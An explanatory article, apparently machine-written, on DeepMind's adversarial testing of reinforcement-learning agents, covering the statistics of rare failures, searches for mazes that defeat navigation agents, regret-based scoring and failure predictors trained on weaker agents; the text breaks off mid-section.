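# Adversarial search for rare catastrophic failures of reinforcement-learning agents at DeepMind

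## Why random testing misses rare failures

Adversarial evaluation tests a trained system by searching for situations in which it fails, instead of averaging its results over ordinary situations. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, used it in two studies of reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes in which a navigation agent could not find its goal. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a predictor of failure on weaker versions of an agent and used it to choose the test cases. The agents had good average scores, but a good average is weak evidence about rare failures, mostly for arithmetical reasons.

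### Agents, episodes and failures

An *agent* repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In these studies the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the rewards. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to an end, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards.

Someone testing a finished agent controls only the *initial condition* of an episode, x, such as the shape of a race track, the starting pose of a simulated body, or the layout of a maze. Z stands for the remaining randomness, from the environment and the agent's own choices, which the evaluator can neither set nor see. Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of an episode as c(x, Z), which equals 1 if the episode ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise, so somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a catastrophe.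 They count any collision with a wall in their driving simulator, and a fall in their other test domain, where the agent controls a simulated humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements).

Because of Z, the same starting pose can end in a fall on one run and not on the next. Each initial condition therefore has its own chance of failure,

$$f_*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1).$$

The *test distribution*, $P_X$, determines how often each initial condition occurs. Random testing, which Uesato and colleagues call vanilla Monte Carlo, means drawing initial conditions from $P_X$, running the agent on each and averaging the outcomes. They assume that drawing an initial condition is quick but running the agent is slow, since each run, or episode, takes simulator time or, for a physical machine, real-world time. They therefore measure the size of a test in episodes.

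Three quantities are easy to confuse. The average return, which most evaluations report, is the mean return over the test distribution. The failure probability is the mean of the indicator, $p = E[c(X, Z)]$, or equivalently the mean of $f_*(x)$ over the test distribution. Performance in the worst situation is the largest value of $f_*(x)$ over all x, however rarely that x occurs.

Suppose that two driving agents each crash in one of every 100,000 episodes on average. Agent A has the same 1-in-100,000 chance of crashing on every track, while Agent B always crashes on one track in 100,000 and never crashes on the others. If they otherwise drive equally well, they also have the same average return. But B is certain to crash on its worst track, while A's chance is still 1 in 100,000. Adversarial evaluation assumes that real agents are more like B, whose failures a good choice of tracks can expose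 in a handful of runs. Choosing tracks can't help with A, because no track is worse for it than any other.

A histogram in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows that a maze-navigation agent had a low chance of failing in most mazes but a chance near 1 in a small fraction of them. Random sampling almost never found a maze where failure was that likely. Ruderman and colleagues stress that the agents still matched human players on average.

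Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of inferring p from the worst case. A maze that always defeats the agent is not, alone, evidence about p, since the test distribution may produce such a maze once in a billion draws. The organisers of the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) distinguished the worst case from the probability of failure in their list of open problems. They asked whether one can ensure that a trained system never fails catastrophically, "or bound this probability".

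### What a clean record is worth

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, it gets through one episode with probability 1 − p, and through N independent episodes with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

The approximation is very close when p is small, and under it the chance of seeing no failures depends only on the product pN. An agent that fails on average once every 1/p episodes has about a 37% chance of completing 1/p episodes without failing.

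Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure probability of their final humanoid agent at about 1 in 110,000. The following table gives the chance that random testing of such an agent finds no failures.

| Episodes run | As a multiple of 1/p | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 55,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 110,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 220,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 275,000 | 2.5 | 8.2% |
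| 300,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 330,000 | 3 | 5% |

Training this agent took about 275,000 episodes. An evaluator who tested it for the same number of episodes would still have about a one in twelve chance of seeing no falls. At 300,000 episodes the chance is 6.5%, and the evaluator needs about 330,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one fall. This calculation is behind the claim in the paper's abstract that matching the compute of training is "sometimes insufficient for evaluation".

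The claim is correct, though "sometimes" is doing real work in it. With a budget of 300,000 episodes random testing finds at least one failure more than nine times in ten. The stronger argument is about what people actually do. Evaluation often runs for much less time than training, as Uesato and colleagues point out in the shorter version of the paper that they wrote for a workshop, and the top row of the table shows what follows: after 10,000 episodes, which many would consider a thorough test, the humanoid agent has a spotless record 91% of the time. (The workshop version puts the agent's failure rate at 1 in 150,000. At that rate 300,000 episodes miss every failure 13.5% of the time, and 95% confidence takes about 450,000.)

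The claim in Appendix A of the longer version that the chance of seeing no failure after 2/p random runs is still better than 50% is wrong. The correct figure is $e^{-2}$, about 13.5%. The claim would hold for 1/(2p) runs, where the chance is about 61%, and it falls to 50% at roughly 0.69/p runs. The error makes random testing look worse than it is, but the experimental results do not depend on it.

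In practice the evaluator does not know p and has to infer its plausible values from the test results. If N episodes pass without a failure, a common convention is to rule out every p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives $p \approx \ln(20)/N$, and since ln(20) is about 3, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

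The rule converts the length of a clean record into a bound on the failure rate. A thousand episodes without a failure support the claim that the agent fails less than once in about 330 episodes, but no stronger claim. Three hundred thousand support a bound of 1 in 100,000. The humanoid agent's true failure rate is just under that bound, so an evaluator who by luck saw no failures in 300,000 episodes would be correct to report it. To claim that the agent fails less than once in a million episodes, the evaluator would need a clean record ten times as long.

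The bound also holds only if the episodes are independent, the agent stays the same throughout the test, and the initial conditions come from the distribution the evaluator cares about. Testing an agent without failure on tracks from one generator does not bound its failure rate on tracks from another.

### When one failure outweighs everything else

Whether a bound of 1 in 100,000 is good enough depends on how bad a failure is. In much reinforcement-learning research, the agent gets +1 for success and −1 for failure, so a single failure matters little, and a developer can learn most of what there is to know from a few hundred episodes. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with a self-driving car company that judges the harm of an accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. They use that figure as a concrete example, not as an estimate of the actual harm.

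Count each good mile as +1 and a crash as −100 million, and treat each mile as an episode. The expected return per mile is then about

$$1 - 10^8\,p,$$

which turns negative as soon as p exceeds $10^{-8}$. A car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles is, by the company's own reckoning, better left in the garage. Uesato and colleagues conclude that reasonable confidence in such a car requires a test drive of at least 100 million miles. "At least" is apt, since a car exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and a car with twice the permitted crash rate still has a 13.5% chance. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles, all of them crash-free.

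The average return is misleading when a test contains no crashes. A car that crashes once in 10 million miles, ten times the tolerable rate, has a true expected return of about −9 per mile. But a test of one million miles has a 90% chance of containing no crash, and the measured average is then exactly +1 per mile, the same as for a car that can never crash. The usual error bar doesn't help, because every observation equals +1 and there is no variation from which to compute one.

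Such losses are *heavy-tailed*, in the sense that rare outcomes carry a large share of the expectation. At the break-even rate of $10^{-8}$, the one mile in 100 million that ends in a crash weighs as much as all the others together. An appendix of the DeepMind paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sample averages, to explain why evaluators of ordinary agents need not worry about this and evaluators of cars must. If every return lies between a and b, the inequality limits the chance that the average of N independent episodes is off by t or more:

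$$P(|\text{sample mean} - \text{true mean}| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2Nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

The formula is useful because it requires no information about the agent except the range of its returns, b − a. If returns lie between −1 and +1, about 740 episodes are enough to estimate the average within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the range, and for the car the range is about 100 million. By the formula, estimating the car's average return within 0.5, enough to distinguish an average of about +1 per mile from zero, takes roughly $7 \times 10^{16}$ miles.

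That number overstates the difficulty. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of returns within the range, but the car has only two possible outcomes per mile. The rule of three uses that fact to get 300 million miles, which is about as low as random testing can go. Any further improvement has to come from choosing which situations to test. If most tracks, poses or mazes are harmless and a few account for nearly all the failures, an evaluator who can tell them apart in advance can skip the harmless ones.

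### The two studies and the post of March 2019

In one DeepMind study, Ruderman and colleagues looked for situations in which agents do badly and examined them, but did not estimate how often they arise. In the other, Uesato and colleagues studied both *failure search*, which means finding one failure in as few episodes as possible, and *risk estimation*, which means estimating the failure probability p. Avraham Ruderman, Jonathan Uesato, Ananya Kumar and Pushmeet Kohli worked on both papers.

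Uesato and his eight co-authors posted their paper on 4 December 2018. Csaba Szepesvári, one of the co-authors, was scheduled to give a contributed talk on it three days later at the NeurIPS (2018) Workshop on Security in Machine Learning in Montreal. Uesato and colleagues then presented the work as a poster at the main ICLR conference in 2019. The maze study also dates from 2018, and Ruderman presented it on 6 May 2019 at ICLR's Safe Machine Learning workshop in New Orleans. According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), 14 of the workshop's 35 accepted papers dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, and only three dealt with safe reinforcement learning. In the invited talk on robustness, Ian Goodfellow urged researchers to consider threats other than small perturbations.

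Uesato and colleagues use an adversary that only picks starting poses and tracks that the agent's training distribution could have produced. The failures it finds can therefore occur without an attacker, given enough episodes.

On 28 March 2019, between the two conferences, DeepMind published the post by Kohli and colleagues, who treat both studies as a form of debugging. They define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning what its designers intended it to do. They describe three ways of dealing with bugs in learned systems. Adversarial testing searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Robust training builds the specification into the learning process. One method computes limits on how far a network's output can move when its input varies within a given range, then adjusts the network until even the worst output within those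 limits is acceptable. Formal verification tries to prove that no input of a given kind can make the system violate its specification.

Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that testing tends to overestimate how well a system meets its specification, because a search can fail to find counterexamples that exist. No amount of testing can guarantee that the system meets its specification, but a proof can, when there is one. Their own verification method is "sound but incomplete", meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it can fail to prove things that are true.

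In 2019, however, the guarantees were far from covering agents. The post reports robust-training results on two standard sets of small images, and it describes verification in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. An agent falls or crashes after a series of decisions, each of which changes what it observes next, so a proof would have to cover the whole series and the simulator. Of the three approaches, the post reports results on agents only for adversarial testing, where the results depend on how good the adversary is. As a warning, Kohli and colleagues cite image classifiers, many of which looked robust under weak attacks but scored essentially 0% under stronger ones.

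## Searching for mazes that defeat a navigation agent

Ruderman and colleagues tested agents that have to find a goal in a 3D maze, which they see from a first-person view. A procedural generator assembles the maze layouts at random, so an agent can't do well by memorising one of them. The layout is the initial condition x, and the adversary is a search over layouts.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the scoring rules for a similar task in the simulator DeepMind Lab. The agent starts at a random place in a random maze and has two minutes to reach the goal as many times as it can. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and reappears somewhere else. An agent that reaches the goal ten times in every maze averages 100 points. If it instead never reaches the goal in one of every thousand mazes, its average drops only to 99.9.

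### How the search works

DeepMind's researchers searched for mazes that minimised the agent's expected reward, according to Kohli and colleagues. They used *derivative-free optimisation*, which needs only the agent's scores. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can usually calculate how the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter, and use that derivative to guide the search. This isn't possible with a maze, because a wall is either there or not and the score comes from a long run through a simulator.

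The paper's abstract and DeepMind's post give the method and findings but not the search settings or the success rates for single mazes, so the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator draws 20 mazes from the generator and runs the agent ten times on each. The agent reaches the goal almost every time, except in one maze, where it succeeds in seven runs out of ten. The evaluator makes 20 copies of that maze, each with one wall moved, added or removed, and replaces any copy that has no path to the goal. The agent runs ten times on each copy and succeeds only five times on one of them. The evaluator makes the next 20 copies from that one, and over three more rounds the lowest score drops to three, then one, then zero. The search stops at zero, but it would also stop if it ran out of budget or went several rounds without a lower score. The five rounds use 1,000 episodes.

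The repeated runs are needed because a search that picks the lowest of many noisy scores tends to pick mazes where the agent was merely unlucky. An agent that finds the goal 80% of the time in every maze will fail all five of its runs in a given maze with probability $0.2^5$, or 0.032%. Across 1,000 mazes, there is a 27% chance that at least one looks like a total failure. Running the agent again on the final maze and counting only the new episodes removes this bias. If it fails all 50 new runs, the rule of three puts its success rate there below about 6%.

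In the illustration, the search succeeds because mazes that resemble a hard maze are also fairly hard, so the agent's score falls in steps that the search can follow. If a failure depended on one exact arrangement of walls, and all similar mazes were harmless, every copy would score ten out of ten and the scores could not guide the search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* says that adversarial testing in general usually needs either a dense signal of this kind or an expert who knows where to look. This is the reason for learning to predict failures from weaker agents, the subject of the next section. Every round of the search also requires running the agent, which *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) judges would take too much computation in environments more complex than mazes.

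Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) published scores for a related search in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a network to compress race tracks from a handcrafted generator into short lists of numbers, then searched over those numbers with two derivative-free methods. CMA-ES keeps a group of candidates and shifts it towards the better ones, while Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. On the worst track they found, which was full of sharp, unexpected corners, a driving agent crashed consistently and earned a reward of 0.13. On its best track, a simple, nearly rectangular shape, it earned 0.99.

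### Simple mazes and shared failures

The search found mazes where DeepMind's agents failed nearly every time. According to Kohli and colleagues, the agents still failed at a high rate after the researchers removed many of the walls, which made the mazes simpler. This suggests that the agents didn't fail simply because the original mazes were very hard.

Software engineers do something similar when they shrink a crashing input to the smallest version that still crashes, because a small example is easier to diagnose. Removing a wall from a maze can open new routes but can't block existing ones, so a solvable maze stays solvable and the shortest route to the goal gets no longer. Length and intricacy therefore can't explain why an agent still fails in the stripped-down maze.

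A shorter route isn't always easier to find from inside the maze, though. One well-known way out of a maze is to keep a hand on the wall, and *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) reports that its successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall in flat grid mazes. This rule is reliable when all the walls connect. Removing enough walls leaves some of the others disconnected from the rest, and an agent that starts beside one of these can circle it until time runs out. There is no evidence that DeepMind's 3D agents behaved this way, but the example shows how removing walls can make a maze easier for a person and harder for an agent.

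It is uncertain how much easier these mazes are for a person than for the agent. The human-level result concerns average performance across the generator's mazes, and "surprisingly simple" is the researchers' own description of the mazes the search found. A proper comparison would need people's success rates on those same mazes.

Ruderman and colleagues also report that mazes which defeated one agent defeated others, even those with significantly different neural network architectures. An evaluator can therefore keep mazes that took thousands of episodes to find and try them on the next agent in a handful of runs.

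A maze that defeats one agent won't necessarily defeat another. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) used a program to design small mazes, on grids of up to 8 by 8 cells, to be hard for four different solvers: one that always takes the best route, one that explores each branch to its end before turning back, one that follows the right-hand wall, and a DQN, a standard learning agent. The mazes developed differently for each solver. A wall-follower, for example, has different weaknesses from a branch-explorer. If DeepMind's agents failed in the same mazes, they had presumably learned from similar experience or in a similar way.

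### Why different agents fail in the same mazes

The first possible cause is the training mazes. Every maze generator produces some patterns more often than others. It may mostly produce corridors of a certain length, or rarely put the goal behind the starting point. An agent that relies on such a pattern will do no worse until it meets a maze that breaks the pattern. Two networks trained on the same mazes could both learn to rely on the same pattern, even if their architectures are very different. If the training mazes are the cause, retraining the same network on mazes from another generator should make the old failures disappear and new ones appear, and adding a modest number of the failing mazes to the training set should help a lot.

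If the cause is a weakness in how such agents learn, such as poor memory for places already visited or an inability to plan a detour, the same kinds of maze should keep defeating them even when the generator changes. Extra training examples would help slowly if at all, while a better memory or an explicit planner would help at once.

To test whether the failures come from the training distribution or the learning method, researchers could train two architectures on each of two maze generators, search for mazes that defeat each of the four agents, and test each agent on the mazes that defeated the others. Failures shared only by agents trained on the same generator would point to the training distribution, while failures shared by all four would point to the learning method. If all the agents trained on the same kind of maze, transfer of failures between architectures can't distinguish the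 two explanations, because both predict it. Ruderman and colleagues seem to lean towards the training distribution, since they open their abstract by asking whether the distribution over environments contains "important biases".

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how strong such a bias can be. An agent learned to fetch a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the upper right corner. It could navigate well, but it had learned the wrong destination. The habit persisted even when the cheese was placed at random within a small region around the corner during training.

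A more recent case involves networks that solve mazes drawn as pictures. They see the whole maze from above and learn from correct solutions, not from reward. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes one that repeatedly blocks off corridors that lead nowhere until only the path from start to goal is left. This method works for any maze without loops. The generator behind the training and test mazes had always placed the start at a dead end. When researchers switched that setting off, a recurrent network of this type and a second kind of network both failed on mazes that dead-end filling would have solved. Two architectures also failed together in DeepMind's study, but here the setting responsible is known.

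There is also evidence for a weakness in learning. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trained robot navigation policies on several map generators and found that the diversity of generators mattered more for generalisation than anything else, which supports the training distribution as a cause. But mazes were still the hardest maps for every policy. Even the policy trained on all the generators ran out of time in 19.1% of its maze runs. It had learned to avoid collisions but did not commit to a long detour when the direct way was blocked. Adding a memory layer raised success by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly in mazes. The most effective change was to give the policy directions from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, after which the memory layer gave no further benefit. These robots sense only distances and a few other numbers, so they may lack abilities that DeepMind's agents had.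 Still, both causes affected the same system, and addressing only one would have fixed only part of the problem.

### Mazes that the generator would never build

An adversary that edits walls can produce mazes outside the test distribution without anyone noticing. The mazes in the cheese experiment come from Kruskal's algorithm, which opens walls between cells until exactly one route connects every pair of cells. An 8-by-8 grid has 112 possible walls between neighbouring cells, of which the algorithm always opens 63 and leaves 49. Removing any more creates a loop, so the resulting maze has probability zero under this generator, even if it looks ordinary.

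Whether that applies to DeepMind's mazes depends on their generator. Kohli and colleagues remark that random sampling almost never turned up a maze with a high chance of failure. That is equally consistent with a generator that produces such mazes once in a million draws and with one that cannot produce them at all.

A maze outside the test distribution contributes nothing to the failure probability p, so an agent could fail in a thousand such mazes and still have a p of zero. The adversary in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* avoids this problem because it draws its candidates from $P_X$. A maze search could do much the same by varying the generator's random seed or settings instead of the finished walls. The compressed worlds of Everett and colleagues are a compromise, since a network trained on a generator's output will usually rebuild worlds that resemble that output.

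A maze that the generator could not produce can still be a useful test. Real buildings are not designed to match an agent's training distribution, so if a robot has to cross one, failure in a simple layout is evidence that the agent never learned to navigate in general. To report that failure as a risk, however, an evaluator needs a separate argument that such layouts will occur.

### Solvable mazes and regret

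An adversary that only minimises reward can easily succeed by walling off the goal. Any agent would then earn nothing, so the test provides no information about the one being tested. In the illustration, the evaluator discarded such mazes. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), which generates 16-by-16 grid mazes for testing an agent, places the start and the goal after the walls, at the two open cells that are farthest apart.

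Checking for a path doesn't remove the whole problem, because a maze can be solvable and still be hard for every agent. Everett and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their other environment, where four agents harvest resources that grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The search cut the agents' reward from an average of 0.61 to 0.05 by scattering the resources too far apart to speed each other's regrowth. Much of that drop would occur with any group of agents, however skilled.

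Later work often scores a test by *regret* instead, which is the gap between what the best possible agent would earn in an environment and what the agent under test earns there:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, x) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', x) - U(\pi, x),$$

where $U(\pi, x)$ is the expected return of policy π in maze x. When no agent can reach the goal, both terms are zero and so is the regret.

In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, an agent that reaches the goal in time scores 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit it used. Suppose it otherwise scores zero, and consider two hypothetical mazes. In the winding maze, the best agent needs 90% of the time limit, and the agent under test matches that in half of its runs and gets lost in the rest. In the open maze, the best agent needs 10% of the limit, while the agent under test reaches the goal in one run out of five and takes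 half the limit to do it.

| | Winding maze | Open maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent's reward | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Reward of the agent under test | 0.095 | 0.11 |
| Regret | 0.095 | 0.80 |

An adversary that minimises reward selects the winding maze by a small margin, whereas one that maximises regret selects the open maze, where regret is more than eight times as high. A developer would want to see the open maze, which is also much closer to the simple mazes that made DeepMind's result surprising.

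Regret is difficult to measure because the evaluator does not have the best possible agent for comparison. A path-finding algorithm can compute the shortest route through a grid maze, but it knows the whole map. An agent that sees only its surroundings sometimes has to guess at a junction, so part of its regret against the algorithm is bad luck. Another agent with the same limited view is a fairer standard.

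PAIRED, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, alongside an adversary that builds the mazes. The adversary's reward is the regret, which is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it is rewarded for building mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. It gets no reward for impossible mazes, but early in training it places walls at random and mostly builds impossible ones, which give it no information about how to improve.

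DeepMind's transfer result suggests another weakness in this arrangement, which is that the antagonist may share the protagonist's fault. If it also earns 0.11 in the open maze, the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is 0.80, and the adversary searches elsewhere. A second learned agent is therefore least reliable as a standard in the mazes where both agents fail. In PAIRED the antagonist keeps training on the adversary's mazes, which may correct some shared faults, but an evaluator who only compares two finished agents lacks this protection. For mazes it seems safer to use the path-finding algorithm as well, even though it is somewhat too strict.

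PAIRED has also done poorly against a simpler approach. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL, which makes small edits to existing mazes and keeps those with high estimated regret. This is close to the wall-moving search described above, but with a different score. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), agents trained with ACCEL solved one held-out maze in 79% of attempts, and agents trained with PAIRED solved it in 1%. A version of PAIRED with an added evolutionary step reached 50%, but with a standard error of 27 points over only five training runs. These figures measure the trained agents, not how well each adversary would find faults in a finished agent. But an adversary that keeps producing impossible mazes is of little use for either training agents or finding their faults.

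Solvable tests also become scarcer as the tests vary in more ways. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) varies both the agent's instructions and the layout, and a random pairing of the two rarely has a solution. For example, the instructions might require opening a red door in a layout that has none. The paper's method, ATLAS, prioritizes solvable pairs at the edge of the agent's ability, and agents trained this way consistently outperform those trained on random pairs.

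Regret also reveals failures like the one with the cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes, and reaching it earns 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 of average reward, so training puts almost no pressure on it to change. In the one remaining maze, its regret can be as high as 1. The *minimax regret* rule, which prefers the policy whose largest regret is smallest, would favour an agent that looks for the cheese over this one. But the adversary can expose the failure only if it can move the cheese. If it can only rearrange walls, the corner-seeking agent reaches the cheese every time.

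## Training a failure predictor on weaker agents

The maze search had to run the agent on every layout it considered. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues avoid most such runs with a *failure predictor*, a learned function f(x) that approximates the agent's true probability of failure, $f_*(x)$, from the initial condition alone. Computing f(x) is much faster than running an episode, so an evaluator can score thousands of tracks or poses drawn from the test distribution $P_X$ and run the agent only on those with high scores. The paper's workshop version calls the predictor an *adversarial value function* (AVF). In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the reward to expect from a given situation, and this one does so for an imaginary adversary that receives a reward of 1 each time the agent fails.

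### The car and the humanoid

The car drives alone in TORCS, a racing simulator. Twelve numbers describe each track by giving the positions and curvatures of its waypoints. The generator draws the waypoints at random and rejects any track that crosses itself. At every step the agent receives 15 numbers about its position, velocity and the nearby track. It earns more reward the faster it moves along the centre line. Any collision with a wall counts as a failure and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 3,600 steps.

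The humanoid stands in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and earns more reward the higher it holds its head. It receives 67 numbers about its joints and their movement. If its head drops below 0.7 metres, that counts as a fall and the episode ends. The initial condition is its starting pose.

Randomly chosen joint angles would often give a pose from which no controller could stay upright, and a fall from such a pose would reveal little about the agent. Uesato and colleagues therefore took starting poses from 100,000 recorded runs of a separately trained humanoid agent. They discarded every run that ended in a fall, along with the first ten seconds of the others. This left about 60 million poses, so the agent under test was unlikely to meet the same one twice. The other agent went on from each pose to the end of its run without falling, which is evidence that a controller can stay upright from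 it. The evidence is weaker for a pose from the last second of a run, since that agent might have fallen a moment later.

### Too few failures to learn from

The finished humanoid agent falls too rarely to provide enough data for training a failure predictor. It falls about once in 110,000 episodes, so running it from random initial conditions for 300,000 episodes would produce only two or three falls. A classifier fitted to the results could be right in more than 99.99% of those episodes by never predicting a fall, and three examples are too few to show whether a bent knee or a tilted torso caused the falls.

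Collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes. By then the evaluator would already know the failure probability to within about 10%, and would hardly need a predictor to estimate it.

### Learning from the training log

Training produces a series of weaker agents that fail more often than the final one. Uesato and colleagues train the failure predictor on those agents' failures, and call this a *continuation approach*. In numerical mathematics, continuation means solving an easy version of a problem and moving gradually towards the hard one. Here the easy version is predicting the failures of an agent that fails often.

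The evaluator first logs every training episode as a triple (x, θ, c), where x is the initial condition, θ describes the agent at that moment, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The agent runs these episodes to learn anyway, so logging them requires no extra simulation.

Next, the evaluator discards the earliest episodes. An untrained humanoid falls from almost any pose, so its falls give little information about which poses are dangerous. Of about 275,000 training episodes for the humanoid, the researchers kept the last 200,000. For driving, where each learner had completed about 270,000 episodes, they kept the last 150,000. The right cut depends on the task. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* compared cuts from 5% to 80% on three other agents. The best classifiers came from discarding the first 50% of episodes for a parking task, 30% for a driving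 task and 10% for a walking humanoid.

The remaining episodes still come from agents of very different ability, so the predictor also takes as input a description of the agent, θ. This contains the training iteration divided by the total number of iterations. For the humanoid, θ also contains the amount of exploration noise, because copies of that agent collected experience in parallel with different amounts of noise added to their actions, and some falls were due to the noise rather than the policy. To score poses for a particular agent, the evaluator can enter that agent's training iteration and set the noise to zero.

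Finally, the evaluator fits the predictor by minimising the *cross-entropy* loss, averaged over the log:

$$-\big[c \log f(x,\theta) + (1-c)\log(1-f(x,\theta))\big].$$

If the predictor gives a 1% chance of failure, its loss is about 4.6 if the agent fails and 0.01 if it doesn't. When the agent fails in 1% of such cases, no other prediction gives a lower average loss, so minimising the loss pushes the predictions towards the actual probabilities. Training on one graphics processor took 4.5 minutes for the car and 50 minutes for the humanoid.

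The researchers also tuned the predictors' design, such as the number of layers, only on held-out episodes from training. They did not use the results of the later failure searches, because an evaluator with a new agent would not have them.

### Two kinds of predictor

For the car, the predictor is an ordinary neural network with four layers of 32 units and a final function that maps the output to a number between 0 and 1. It is small, with fewer than 4,000 adjustable weights, but its only inputs are the 12 track numbers and the training progress.

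The network's training tracks also differed from the test tracks. The car trained on sharper turns than it would meet in the test, and fewer than 20 of its training tracks could have come from the test distribution $P_X$. None of those led to a failure, so every crash the network learned from happened on a track that the test generator would never produce. The network still cut the search for a crash about 200-fold, presumably because the same kinds of bend are dangerous in both sets.

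Falls are so rare among the better humanoid agents that Uesato and colleagues chose a model that uses each recorded fall more directly. It is a simplified version of the *differentiable neural dictionary*, which stores past examples and looks up the most similar ones. A one-layer network first converts each input into a point in a 16-dimensional space. To score a new pose, the model finds the 32 nearest training points and gives each neighbour i a weight $w_i = \exp(-d_i^2/2)$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the new point. With $y_i = 1$ for a neighbour that ended in a fall, the prediction is

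$$f = \frac{b + \sum_{i:\,y_i=1} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i}.$$

(Both versions of the paper print the weight without the minus sign. Weights would then grow with distance, contrary to the behaviour the paper describes, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

b is a *pseudocount*, which the model learns along with its other parameters. It acts like b imaginary falls and b imaginary successes added to the evidence. Close neighbours have weights much larger than b, so the prediction is roughly the share of them that fell. If all the neighbours are far away, their weights approach zero and the prediction approaches b/(2b), or one half. The following values assume b = 0.1, an invented figure.

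| The 32 nearest training points | Predicted chance of a fall |
|---|---|
| All at distance 0.5, no falls | 0.35% |
| All at distance 0.5, one fall | 3.5% |
| All at distance 3, no falls | 18% |
| All at distance 4, no falls | 47% |

An unfamiliar pose thus scores higher than a pose very close to a known fall. As a probability, 47% is far too high for an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, but it makes the evaluator test the pose instead of treating it as safe. This matters most when estimating the failure probability, because a method that rarely tests a dangerous pose can miss much of the risk. A failure search may waste a few episodes on unfamiliar but harmless poses. The ordinary network used for the car lacks this safeguard and can give a very low score to a track unlike any in its data.

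The safeguard is incomplete because the model measures distance in a learned space. If the first layer ignores a pose feature that never mattered during training, the model will place a pose that is unusual only in that feature near familiar, safe ones and give it a low score.

### Why a weaker agent's failures can be enough

The method depends on the assumption that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate what this requires with a simplified case in which the true failure chance splits into two factors:

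$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

Here g(x) measures how dangerous the starting pose is, regardless of the agent, and h(θ) measures how failure-prone the agent is from any pose. Suppose a weaker agent falls once in 1,000 episodes and the finished agent once in 100,000. If a network needs a fixed number of falls to learn g to a given accuracy, it needs about 100 times as many episodes with the finished agent as with the weaker one.

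The value of h for the finished agent remains hard to learn, because the weaker agent's falls provide no information about it. But an error in h multiplies every score by the same factor. In the next table, the true value of h is 1 for the weaker agent and 0.01 for the finished one, but the predictor uses 0.3 for the finished agent.

| Pose | Weaker agent's chance of a fall | Finished agent's chance of a fall | Predicted chance for the finished agent |
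|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.2% | 6% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| C | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0.006% |

Every prediction is 30 times too high, but the order is still A, B, C, so the evaluator tests the same poses as it would with perfect predictions. The failure probability estimator is also unaffected, because it too depends only on the ratios between scores. This helps in practice because a predictor trained on weaker agents will usually overstate the finished agent's risk.

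However, the split can't be exact for every agent. If training divides the failure chance of every pose by 100, the finished agent can fail at most 1% of the time even in its worst pose. An agent that always crashes on one rare track, like Agent B in the first section, can't be split this way if earlier versions crashed 100 times as often overall. Uesato and colleagues accept that real agents don't factorise exactly, and rely on the network to learn how the danger of each pose changes as the agent improves, provided the log contains enough data.

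### When the old failures mislead

Ranking starting poses by old failures can be worse than not ranking them. Suppose that 1% of starting poses lean backwards, and a weaker humanoid agent falls in 10% of its episodes from them. Another 0.1% have crossed legs, and it falls in 1% of its episodes from those. A log of 200,000 episodes then contains about 200 backward falls and two falls from crossed legs. Further training teaches the agent to recover from every backward lean but doesn't change how often it falls from crossed legs. The finished agent falls once in 100,000 episodes, always from crossed legs.

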